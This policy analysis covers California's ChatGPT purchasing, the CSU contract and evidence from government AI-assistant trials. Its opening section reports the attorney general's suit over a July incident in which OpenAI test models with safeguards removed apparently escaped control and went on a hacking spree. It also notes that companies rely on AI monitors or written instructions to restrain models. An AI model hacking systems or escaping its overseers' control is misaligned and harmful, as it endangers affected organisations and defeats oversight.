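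Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, which was announced in September and followed by a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He says the company handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and will continue to. He also points out that the company published its own technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected.

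Those publications are useful, but they don't answer the accusation, because a company chooses what to publish and may leave out records an investigator has subpoenaed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research "terrifying". In OpenAI's favor, Bonta sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often need longer than that to produce internal documents. This dispute should be the easiest to settle, since the court can compare what Bonta requested with what he received.

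OpenAI's broadest defense is that Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this some support. It reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. And if OpenAI misled its customers about its safeguards, the fact that its competitors' safeguards were just as weak would be no defense.

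### Suing a supplier while buying from it

Voters elect Bonta separately from the governor, and he needed no permission from Newsom or CDT to sue on behalf of "the People of the State of California." The lawsuit and the agreement look contradictory mainly because both are in California's name.

CDT can't have been surprised, though, because Bonta's investigation had been public for at least two months by December 1, when CDT reportedly completed the agreement. It could have waited a few months with little more than some inconvenience to agencies, which could already get the same discount under OpenAI's national offer. The argument for going ahead is that departments were going to buy ChatGPT anyway, and the state can protect itself better under a contract it negotiated.

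Neither office appears to have commented on the overlap. Constantin reported the lawsuit alongside the agreement but quoted no state official on how the two fit together. Bonta wrote in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the agreement did not become public until 12 days later.

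California had already kept a contract with Amazon while suing the company. Bonta sued in 2022, accusing Amazon of keeping prices high by penalizing merchants who sold for less elsewhere. In 2025, CDT was still telling departments that they could buy AI tools through the state's cloud contract. A large government that stopped buying from every company it was suing would soon run short of suppliers, and its lawyers might hesitate to sue a company that its departments depended on.

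The comparison with Amazon is limited because the company's treatment of merchants has almost no bearing on whether its cloud service is secure. Bonta's accusations against OpenAI, however, are about computer security and honesty, which matter a great deal to a department deciding whether to give OpenAI its documents.

### Experimental models and the product California is buying

OpenAI can reply that Bonta is suing over its experiments and that California is buying a finished product. Bonta's complaint supports part of this, because he writes that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but removes or omits them during experiments. OpenAI says the protections in its commercial products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. It also says the incident did not affect customer data or interrupt its services.

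OpenAI was testing two models at the time of the attack. It attributes much of the activity to a research model that it uses only internally. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now the default for ChatGPT in Word and Excel. A county clerk who asks ChatGPT to tidy a spreadsheet may therefore be using a model that took part in the incident, though the clerk's version has safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the test.

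For that clerk, the risk is small. Agents in the July tests were trying to solve hacking problems, while an assistant that adds up a column of figures has a different goal and less freedom to act. The risk grows when an agency lets ChatGPT work through many steps on its own and connects it to email, files or other systems. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators choose which features are on, so an agency could start with just the chat window and leave those connections off until it has tested them.

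At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT itself, accusing the company of harming children and deceiving adults, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia, Boone reported. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model. The suits are mostly about people who turn to a chatbot for advice or company, so they are less relevant to an employee summarizing a budget. A department that wanted to offer ChatGPT to the public would need to take them seriously.

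If Bonta wins, agencies will probably keep access to ChatGPT, because he is asking for changes in how OpenAI tests and describes its models, not for a ban on selling them. But stricter testing could delay new models, and a very large penalty might make OpenAI less willing to offer discounts.

### California's rules for excluding a supplier

No California law appears to bar an agency from buying from a company just because the attorney general has sued it. The state's rules on excluding suppliers mostly depend on whether a court has already ruled against the company. Under the Public Contract Code, for example, a state agency can suspend a company for up to three years after a conviction for fraud, bribery or certain other offenses connected with public works contracts. Companies that sell to the state must also swear that federal courts have not repeatedly held them in contempt for defying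 National Labor Relations Board orders in the past two years. Bonta's suit is civil and undecided, and it does not involve bidding or labor law.

An agency has more room for judgment when it decides whether a particular bidder is "responsible". In *City of Inglewood–Los Angeles County Civic Center Authority v. Superior Court* (1972), the California Supreme Court held that responsibility includes trustworthiness as well as the ability to do the work. Before rejecting the lowest bidder on these grounds, the agency must tell the bidder about the evidence against it and let it respond, but the agency doesn't have to hold a trial-like hearing. Debarment, which shuts a company out of all government work for years, generally requires a fuller hearing.

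The Inglewood case was about a construction contract that the agency had to award to the lowest responsible bidder. CDT had more freedom because it was negotiating with vendors and could consider many factors besides price. It could probably have treated OpenAI's admissions about July as a reason for caution without waiting for a court to rule on Bonta's accusations. A lawsuit by itself would have been weaker evidence, since anyone can file one and the defendant has not yet had a chance to respond.

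A victory for Bonta would give the state better grounds for excluding OpenAI but might not lead to exclusion. Newsom's March 2026 order asked officials to consider exclusions on privacy and civil liberties grounds, so a judgment about misleading safety claims might not qualify. Many suits of this kind also settle, with the company paying and changing its practices without admitting wrongdoing, so purchasing officers may never have a court finding to rely on.

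Agencies can make their own decisions without waiting for CDT. None is required to order, so a cautious agency can hold off to see how the case develops, and a city can adopt its own policy on suppliers in litigation with the state.

### Whether to believe OpenAI's promises

Bonta's case bears on how much an agency should rely on OpenAI's promises, even if the July incident never affected ChatGPT Enterprise. Many of the protections agencies are buying are promises about what happens on OpenAI's computers. A city's technology staff can check who has an account, but they can't confirm that OpenAI keeps their prompts out of training. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made assurances to customers about its security and then failed to follow its own policies. If that is true, an agency has reason to ask for evidence that OpenAI keeps its other promises.

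Bonta's experience with OpenAI also gives agencies a reason to be careful. In October 2025, after investigating the company's restructuring for a year and a half and negotiating hard over safety, he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). About a year later, he accused the company in court of putting growth ahead of safety. He may have been too optimistic in 2025, or he may be too harsh now.

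The accusation about subpoenas should worry customers most. If an agent with access to a county's files deleted some of them or sent them to the wrong place, the county would need OpenAI's records to find out what happened and whom to notify. If OpenAI answered the county the way Bonta says it answered him, the county might never know which residents were affected.

The other side has a fair case. A customer with a contract can demand things a member of the public can't, and OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to treat government customers well. It admitted mistakes in August, before anyone had sued it over the incident, and commissioned an independent report. If it is right that every major AI company has the same problem, agencies that chose Claude or Gemini instead would still have to ask how those companies test their models.

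On balance, the allegations justify stricter conditions more than a boycott, at least for the low-risk office work SITeS is meant for. CDT could require OpenAI to notify agencies promptly of any loss of control that reaches systems holding their data, and to hand over relevant records within a fixed number of days. It could also ask for an independent audit of how the company separates its experiments from its commercial services. The contract may already include such terms, but neither CDT nor OpenAI has announced any.

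## The California State University's ChatGPT contract

The California State University (CSU), a system of 22 public universities, bought ChatGPT for half a million people nearly two years before the statewide agreement. It signed the contract with OpenAI on January 17, 2025, without competing bids. The contract ran out in June 2026 and CSU renewed it, which is one example of what can happen when a first ChatGPT contract ends.

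| Period | Users covered | Total price | Price per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $8.00 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| July 2026 to June 2029 | Up to 675,000 | $13 million a year | About $1.60 |

CSU can cancel the renewed contract each year with advance notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. Students can keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate.

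CSU's yearly bill fell by 13% on renewal. The price per user fell by 36%, to about $19 a year, partly because more people were eligible. CSU has about 533,000 students and employees, based on figures in Local News Matters (2026), and the price would be about $24 if only they were counted.

In the 2025 order form, OpenAI agreed to keep CSU's price at $30 per license per year if CSU renewed for at least half as many licenses. A similar clause would protect state agencies from a price increase when the California discount ends.

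California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* says the closest competitor wanted $8 per user per month. For 675,000 users, that would be about $65 million a year. OpenAI's standard version would also have cost CSU $8 under the 2025 contract, which offered it as a $5.50 upgrade to the basic $2.50 license. The basic license had tighter limits. Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* told users they could send 10 messages every five hours to GPT-4o, the main model at the time, before switching to a smaller one. If the competitor's $8 product had no such limits, the gap between the two offers was smaller than it looks.

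CSU also wanted to spare existing ChatGPT users from having to "start from scratch with a new service". Tillipman warned federal agencies about this kind of dependence on a familiar product. It did not lead to a higher price for CSU, though it may have made CSU less interested in other offers.

### Nineteen dollars a year

A state agency can't use CSU's $19 per person per year as a benchmark, because CSU pays $13 million however much its students use ChatGPT, while an agency under the statewide agreement pays only for what it uses. CSU's price works out to about $1.60 per person per month. At half price, that amount would buy an agency about 42 summaries of a 50-page report, using GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI can afford to charge CSU so little per person partly because many eligible people rarely or never use the service.

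The gap nearly disappears if only activated accounts are counted. About 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts, according to EdSource figures cited in The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026). That is roughly 250,000 people, so CSU pays about $4.30 a month for each of them. An agency would pay $5 for an employee with $10 of usage at list price.

OpenAI may also value students more than county clerks because a student who learns to work with ChatGPT may later ask an employer for it. The University of California (UC), the state's other large university system, got an even lower price in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* that UC will pay $1.2 million for a year of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex for more than 300,000 students and 265,000 employees. This is about $2 per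 person, a ninth of CSU's price. UC may have to pay extra for heavy use, which would explain some of the difference. If UC doesn't have to pay extra, CSU has a good reason to ask for a lower price before its next chance to cancel.

### Terms of the 2025 contract

The published 2025 contract covers many subjects that OpenAI left out of its statewide announcement. CDT may have negotiated quite different terms. CSU may also have changed its terms in the 2026 renewal, which it does not appear to have published.

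CSU and OpenAI started from an OpenAI form that calls the parties "OpenAI" and "Customer". Some clauses instead refer to "Contractor", "CSU" and "University Data", which suggests that CSU's lawyers added those clauses. The last column of the table is an inference from that wording.

| Subject | Terms | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | CSU keeps its rights in what users enter and owns the answers | OpenAI's form |
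| Confidentiality | OpenAI must treat prompts and answers as confidential | OpenAI's form |
| Subpoenas | OpenAI must tell CSU immediately about demands for its data, unless the law forbids it | Added by CSU |
| Security incidents | OpenAI must report unauthorized use or disclosure of data within 72 hours and pay for the response | Added by CSU |
| Insurance | OpenAI must carry $10 million of cyber coverage | Added by CSU |
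| Liability | Each side owes at most what CSU paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions | OpenAI's form |
| Price | Fixed for the term, with the renewal protection | Negotiated for this order |
| Termination for breach | Either side can leave if the other does not fix a serious breach within 30 days | OpenAI's form |
| Loss of funding | CSU owes nothing further if the legislature stops funding the contract | Added by CSU |

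An agency should look closely at the liability limit, which would have let CSU recover up to about $15 million in the second year. Under the same clause, an agency that spends $5,000 a month on ChatGPT could recover only $60,000, which might not cover its legal fees after a serious breach. The limit does not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or breaches of confidentiality, so CSU might recover more if OpenAI leaked the university's prompts. It still applies to other security failures, such as one that destroyed files without exposing them.

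The 72-hour rule partly addresses the concern in Bonta's lawsuit about getting records from OpenAI. After an incident, the company must explain what happened, identify the data and cooperate with CSU's investigation, which may include giving staff access to its logs. But the 72 hours begin only when OpenAI learns of the problem, so the deadline helps little if the company is as slow to notice as Bonta says it was in July.

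The ban on training models on what CSU's users enter and the answers they get may also have a gap. OpenAI's standard data addendum allows it to use information derived from personal data "to improve OpenAI's systems and services" once the information no longer identifies anyone. The addendum prevails where it conflicts with the main contract. OpenAI may only want statistics on which features people use, but a careful buyer would add a sentence to rule out training on this information.

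CSU had no general right to cancel in 2025, so it could not leave just because professors disliked the product or few students used it. It could leave with a partial refund if OpenAI made the product or its security materially worse. It could also leave in a few other narrow cases, such as if ChatGPT turned out to be inaccessible to people with disabilities. The annual right to cancel is therefore an improvement. Agencies under the statewide agreement need such a right less because they have not promised to spend anything.

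### Who used it

The Orion, a student newspaper at Chico State, reported that users had activated more than 140,000 accounts by September 2025. The later figure of 47% shows that the number kept growing, but someone who logged in once counts the same as a daily user. CSU does not appear to have published how many people use their accounts each month.

The best evidence on how people used AI comes from a survey that CSU sent to all its students and employees in fall 2025. Researchers at San Diego State University designed it. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports 94,060 responses, from 80,626 students (about 17% of all CSU students), 6,085 faculty and 7,349 other staff.

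| Respondents who | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly use AI | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Use ChatGPT | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Get AI tools through their university | About 25% | More than half | 68% |
| Report a positive effect on their studies or work | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Worry about AI's effect on job security | 82% | 78% | 74% |

Staff, the group most like state agency employees, were the most positive and were much more likely than students to use an official account. Only about a quarter of the students who used ChatGPT said they used CSU's version, according to survey results in Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), an NPR story. Most used the free version, even though CSU was already paying for a better one. They may have already had personal accounts, or preferred not to do their coursework in an account their university controls.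 An agency that buys ChatGPT to get its employees off personal accounts should expect some of them to keep using those accounts.

Researchers asked about positive and negative effects separately, and many people reported both. Among faculty, 52% saw a negative effect on their work, and slightly more saw a positive one. About 35% of students said AI had harmed their learning, and 65% doubted that it benefits education.

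People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond to the survey, and their opinions don't measure how much anyone learned. One of CSU's headline figures, that 97% of faculty "say they verify AI output", is also misleading. The survey statement, as listed in Cal State East Bay's *CSU AI Survey*, was about whether checking is necessary, and many people who think it is will skip it when they are busy. The researchers are repeating the survey in 2026 and previewed early findings in September, according to San Diego State University's *News & Press Coverage*.

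### The fight over the contract

Opponents objected first to the contract's cost. CSU faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed the contract. At San Francisco State, a CSU campus, administrators had proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors, according to an article published by the AAUP, a national association of professors. Martha Kenney, a San Francisco State professor who co-wrote a petition against the contract, said ChatGPT was "not right for the CSU at this budget moment."

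Canceling would have covered only 9% of the cut, but $13 million a year could pay for a lot of teaching. CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, had described the original $16.9 million as "one-time funds". That was a reasonable defense of an 18-month contract, because a university can't safely use one-time money for permanent salaries, but it is a weaker defense of a three-year renewal.

Critics also doubt that ChatGPT helps students learn. The Action Network petition *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans* calls it a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI did not design or train for education. A computer science student at San José State told NPR that she had used AI "as a crutch" for coding and ended up avoiding the basics she was supposed to learn.

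Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Chico State, replies that students will use these tools anyway, and that without a university license only those with money would get the good versions. This is a fair argument, but the survey weakens it because most students who used ChatGPT were still on the free version. But an information systems student at Long Beach told NPR that she uses the CSU version for research and practice quizzes and would struggle to pay for her own subscription.

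Students also complained about confusing rules. Among faculty who answered the survey, 18% forbade AI, 22% discouraged it, 19% encouraged it and 6% required it. A student with five courses could easily face three different policies. In May 2026, CSU promised "clear, consistent" guidance, but a spokesperson had no details to give Local News Matters. CSU also says professors keep full authority over their classrooms, which limits how consistent the rules can be.

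The complaint about consultation is strongest for the first contract. The announcement surprised faculty and students, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*. CSU had an advisory committee on generative AI, which first met in January 2024. Its subcommittees on teaching, privacy and productivity date only from April 2025, three months after signing, as California State University's *Reimagining AI in Higher Education* shows. NPR obtained a planning document from December 2024 in which university leaders called the partnership "a huge branding opp". Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, said the document showed how thoughtfully CSU had chosen a vendor.

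CSU handled the renewal better. The committee and its three subcommittees, which include students, faculty and staff, unanimously recommended it. Clark also argued that the petition did not represent the community and that the survey showed strong support for AI. But the researchers did not ask whether CSU should pay for ChatGPT, and someone who finds AI useful may still prefer that CSU spend the money on professors.

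Some critics objected to OpenAI itself. After the company signed its Pentagon contract in February 2026, the faculty union, the California Faculty Association, campaigned against renewal in *CSU AI Contractor OpenAI Partners with Trump's Department of War*. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, worried that by handing out ChatGPT, CSU was telling vulnerable students that the chatbot was safe. CSU plans to add mental health notices to the service.

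The dispute continued after the renewal. At a protest on October 20, 2026, San Diego State students called on CSU to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). If CSU's yearly right to cancel follows the contract year, its first chance to leave will come in the summer of 2027.

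## What other governments found when staff used AI assistants

Governments that have tried AI assistants mostly report that employees like them and believe they save time. There is much less evidence that residents get faster or better service, because few governments have compared employees who had an assistant with similar employees who did not.

### Pennsylvania's eight hours a week

The best-known result comes from Pennsylvania, which gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees in 14 agencies in a yearlong pilot that ended in March 2025. OpenAI advertised an average saving of eight hours a week in a webinar notice, GovEvents' *ChatGPT Enterprise in Government* (2025). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reported a saving of 95 minutes a day in *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), which is 7 hours and 55 minutes over five days and agrees with OpenAI's figure.

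The 95 minutes is the average of participants' estimates in an exit survey. Nobody timed the work, and the state did not publish how many people answered the survey. Participants also estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day. If both estimates are right, they did in 35 minutes what would otherwise have taken more than two hours. That is believable for a first draft of a long memo, but less believable as a daily average for a group in which 48% used ChatGPT only occasionally.

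The participants were volunteers, and officials picked the first group by hand. Most were 35 to 54 years old with a postgraduate degree, and the state warns that they did not represent its workforce. It also suspects that some people who stopped using ChatGPT ignored the surveys, which would raise the average time saved. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced during the first phase that about 50 human resources and technology employees had estimated a larger saving of 105 minutes a day.

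Estimates like these are good evidence of what employees find useful. Pennsylvania collected 599 surveys and learned that people mainly wanted help with writing (36% of reported uses) and research (27%). It also learned about ChatGPT's failures, such as repeatedly citing cases that did not exist when one participant asked legal questions.

The estimates can't show how long the same work would have taken without ChatGPT. An employee may remember the afternoon when ChatGPT saved three hours and forget the ten minutes spent fixing an email. Work also gets faster or slower for other reasons, such as a quiet month or a new colleague. A comparison group without the assistant helps because those changes affect both groups.

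Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the pilot cost $108,000 for licenses, training and support, or about $617 per participant. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $40, each participant had to save about 15 hours to cover that cost. By their own estimates, participants saved that much time in ten working days. If they saved only a tenth as much time as they estimated, it would have taken about 100.

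Some results are easier to check than the minutes saved. Pennsylvania's technology contracts required vendors to comply with 93 policies totaling more than 500 pages, and employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. Vendors can see that improvement, although employees might have managed it without ChatGPT if they had been given the time.

### North Carolina, Minnesota and Massachusetts

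North Carolina's treasurer ran a 12-week pilot of ChatGPT in spring 2025, and OpenAI supplied it free, according to WFAE (2025). Researchers at North Carolina Central University analyzed the results, which made the measurement more independent than a company's own success story, but they too relied on participants' estimates. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to 60 minutes or more a day for a group of 36 people, who again did not represent the whole staff.

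The researchers planned to survey participants every two weeks but appear to have received only 38 surveys, about one per person. They also modeled their report closely on Pennsylvania's. One comment they attribute to a pilot participant, about a final product "more fitting for the target audience", appears word for word in Pennsylvania's earlier report. The comment may be left over from a template, but it makes the others harder to rely on.

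By 2026, the treasurer's office was describing the result as a 10% increase in productivity (Elon News Network, 2026). The published analysis doesn't include that figure. The office may have converted it from the time estimates, since 48 minutes is 10% of an eight-hour day, but employees who save time don't necessarily produce more. The office has since expanded to more than 150 AI product licenses.

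The treasurer's office also used ChatGPT to look for unclaimed property, such as forgotten accounts that the state holds for their owners. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer (2025) said in June that preliminary findings "could total in the millions of dollars". This would benefit residents, but judging ChatGPT's contribution requires knowing how much money the state has returned and how much it would have found with an ordinary database search.

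Minnesota has a stronger case because translation is easier to check. Its Enterprise Translations Office has six linguists who serve 25 state agencies. ChatGPT writes a first draft, and a linguist corrects it. OpenAI's *Six linguists, twenty-five agencies, one translation engine* (2026) reports that native speakers preferred ChatGPT's Spanish translations to those by humans alone in a blind test the office ran before adopting this method. OpenAI did not publish the number of translations or raters. In Route Fifty's *4 questions to ask before turning to AI for translation services* (2026), a state official said the office had halved translation time for some languages.

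The office's director, Adam Taha, estimates that it handles 400 to 600 requests a month and saves $120,000 to $140,000 a month, or roughly $200 to $350 per request. The savings are what Minnesota would otherwise pay outside translators, so they include the value of having an in-house office as well as the value of ChatGPT. Taha does not appear to have subtracted the linguists' salaries. The office could find ChatGPT's share by timing its linguists as they translate a sample of documents from scratch.

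In a much larger rollout, Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to its whole executive branch of about 40,000 people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Employees can choose whether to use it, and officials ruled out using it to decide who is eligible for services. Officials expect shorter waits for residents, but Government Technology's launch article, *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce*, includes no measured results. The state started with its technology office and planned to add other agencies over the following months, which would have let it compare agencies that already had ChatGPT with those still waiting, though technology staff are an unusual group to start with.

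OpenAI also says that Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time to digitize a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. At the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to OpenAI, most initial reports for literature reviews took under 30 minutes to produce, down from days or months. These are useful examples of what is possible, but OpenAI has every reason to pick its best ones. Their value also depends on details OpenAI left out, such as how many forms Georgia digitizes each year and how long CDC experts spend turning an initial report into a finished review.

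### Britain's trials of Microsoft Copilot

British estimates were much lower than Pennsylvania's. From September to December 2024, the government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, though 17% noticed no clear saving. Users picked a range, and researchers used its midpoint to calculate the average. They counted the top answer, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes, even if someone had saved 95, which would have lowered the average somewhat.

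Programmers reported saving more time, 56 minutes a day, in a separate British trial of AI coding assistants with more than 1,000 technical staff (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*).

The Department for Business and Trade studied the use of its 1,000 licenses more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analyzed diaries in which 300 employees recorded each task they did with Copilot during one week. It counted time as lost when an employee didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. This adjustment reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 36 minutes, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents had the largest saving after the adjustment, at 1.3 hours.

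The researchers also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarized reports better and faster, taking under 13 minutes compared with nearly 42 for the others. But they took longer to analyze a spreadsheet and made more mistakes. With only two or three people in each group, one person's skill could explain either result.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Productivity was not a main aim of the study, and the researchers collected little data on it, so these findings do not show that Copilot failed to improve productivity.

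The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared how long 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other employees said they spent on eight routine tasks. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

That number is hard to interpret. The savings on individual tasks ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for searching, and averaged 19. If the number is an average per task, the total would be more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users thought Copilot saved them even one hour. The study is better evidence that users spent less time on these tasks than of how much time they saved in a day.

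The estimate also depends heavily on how researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. It was only 10 to 12 minutes until they accounted for employees' interest in AI. They suggest that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks even without Copilot, which would hide part of its benefit. This may be right, but the department couldn't check because it had not measured anyone's work before the trial.

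### A randomized trial at Ireland's central bank

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the assistant at random. Enthusiasts then end up in both groups, so any large difference in results is probably due to the assistant. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland. Volunteers chose between a document task and a data task and took a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

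On the document task, employees answered questions about insurance companies' reports. Those with AI finished in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the AI users' answers 17% higher. People who had done poorly on the first test gained the most. AI helped when the answer was in one part of a document, but it did worse than unaided employees on questions that required combining information from throughout the document.

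On the data task, employees with AI were no faster and scored 12% lower. This matches what the Department for Business and Trade saw in its 11 observed sessions, and makes it more likely that the pattern there was real. Averaging the two tasks would have hidden the most useful lesson, which is that such a tool is suited to reading but not to spreadsheet work.

Participants recorded their own times, but they used a clock and had a 60-minute limit, rather than estimating from memory weeks later. The bigger limitation is that these were set exercises. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that controlled experiments isolate the effect of AI well but often lack realism. In an ordinary office, people can choose not to use the tool, and colleagues interrupt them.

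*Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* (Leigh and Wong, 2024) is the registered plan for an Australian experiment that would make a similar comparison for policy work. Each public servant would do two tasks with AI and two without, and independent officials would grade the answers. The planned sample was only 10 to 20 participants, enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. The registry entry lists no results.

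| Study | People with the assistant | How researchers measured time | Reported result | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 175 | Users' estimates | 95 minutes saved a day | ChatGPT Enterprise, 2024 to early 2025 |
| North Carolina treasurer | 36 | Users' estimates | 30 to 60 minutes or more saved a day | ChatGPT Enterprise, spring 2025 |
| British government | 20,000 | Users' estimates | 26 minutes saved a day | Copilot, late 2024 |
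| Business and Trade | 1,000 | Diaries and 11 observed sessions | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task | Copilot, late 2024 |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Surveys of users and non-users | 19 minutes saved a day, probably an average per task | Copilot, October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Part of a group of 143 | Randomized trial, self-recorded times | Documents 34% faster; data no faster | GPT-4o |

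These trials all used old models. ChatGPT Enterprise ran on GPT-4 when Pennsylvania's trial began, according to ITPro's *Pennsylvania's OpenAI deal shows US authorities are flocking to generative AI*, and California's agencies can now buy far more capable GPT-6.2 models. The poor results on spreadsheets may no longer hold, and invented legal cases should be rarer. Current models can also do whole tasks that nobody in these trials would have given an assistant. The old results probably understate what the technology can do now, but they are more useful as evidence of how offices adopt it, because people's habits and office procedures change more slowly than models.

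### From saved minutes to faster services

Checking an assistant's work takes up some of the time it saves. Suppose a letter takes an employee 30 minutes to write without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT drafts it in 5 minutes and the employee checks it for 10, that saves 15 minutes. But if one letter in ten still goes out with a mistake that takes two hours to fix, and letters written without ChatGPT had no such mistakes, fixing them adds an average of 12 minutes per letter and reduces the saving to 3 minutes.

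Australia's government ran a 2024 trial with more than 5,765 Copilot licenses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary*. The agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that employees spent time verifying and editing Copilot's output, which canceled some of the time Copilot saved, and that up to 7% said it added time to their work. In the trial, 61% of managers could not confidently recognize Copilot's work, so they may not know which documents need a closer look.

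Employees don't always notice errors. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of staff who kept diaries had seen Copilot present something false as fact, and 43% had not. Some of the 43% may have used it only for safe tasks like polishing emails, but others may have missed the errors. More accurate models reduce this problem, though they may also lead people to stop checking.

Many employees also use these tools less than expected. According to Microsoft's records, only about 30% of the department's license holders used Copilot on an average working day. In Pennsylvania, participants expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average but reported using it for half as many. Some forgot it was there, and others were too busy to learn how to use it. If 30% of an office saves half an hour on a given day, the average saving across the whole office is nine minutes.

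Even when AI saves employees time, the public may not benefit. If a permit takes 30 days because it waits 28 days for an inspection, writing the approval letter an hour faster changes nothing for the applicant. To shorten the wait, the agency would have to schedule inspections differently or move employees to where the delay is. Of the Work and Pensions employees who saved time, 89% spent it on other tasks. Those tasks may have been valuable, but the department did not measure whether anyone outside it benefited. North Carolina's treasurer, Brad Briner, told OpenAI that AI would help employees deliver more, but added, "It's probably going to make you busier, too."

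### A test California could run

ChatGPT doesn't have to save much time to cover its price. A light user costs $5 a month under the California agreement, so at $40 an hour, saving about eight minutes a month covers the bill. Five hours of training would cost $200 of that employee's time, more than three years of those bills. The state therefore has less reason to worry about whether ChatGPT pays for itself than about whether it speeds up services without making them less accurate.

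California could find out by comparing offices that adopt ChatGPT early with offices that adopt it later. Suppose a department has 40 local offices that answer written questions about licensing rules. It records their performance for three months, then randomly chooses 20 to get ChatGPT right away. The other 20 get it six months later. Employees leave names and other personal details out of their prompts to keep the risk low.

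The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Average time to answer a question | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early offices, with ChatGPT | 20 days | 14 days | 6 days faster |
| Late offices, still without it | 20 days | 16 days | 4 days faster |

The early offices improved by six days, but the late offices improved by four days without ChatGPT, perhaps because fewer people wrote in that season. ChatGPT's effect was therefore about two days. When the late offices get their accounts, the department can see whether they improve by about two more days.

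Without the lottery, the most eager managers would go first, and their offices might improve even without ChatGPT. The department should also count everyone in the early offices, including people who never open ChatGPT, because it wants to know what happens when an office gets the tool. Employees in the late offices may already use personal accounts, as many students did at the California State University, which would make the official version look less useful than it is. An anonymous survey could show how many do.

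The department should measure the quality of answers as well as their speed, because a quick answer can be wrong. Experienced employees should grade a random sample of answers without knowing which offices they came from. The department should also count how often people write back because the first answer didn't help, and record staff hours, training time, the monthly bill and the model each office used. It would still be worth asking employees to estimate their own savings, to see how far their estimates are from the measured results.

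Few departments can train everyone at once, and Massachusetts introduced ChatGPT in phases even without an experiment to justify it. Drawing lots only changes which offices go first, though some managers will object to making half of them wait for something useful. A department with fewer than 40 offices could draw lots among teams instead, but with just a few teams, one resignation could affect the result more than ChatGPT does.

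CDT could write a standard plan for such tests and ask a university to analyze the results. OpenAI can supply usage records, but only the department knows how long residents waited and whether they got the right answer. Before the test begins, the department should publish what it will measure and what result would lead it to close the accounts, such as more errors with no gain in speed.
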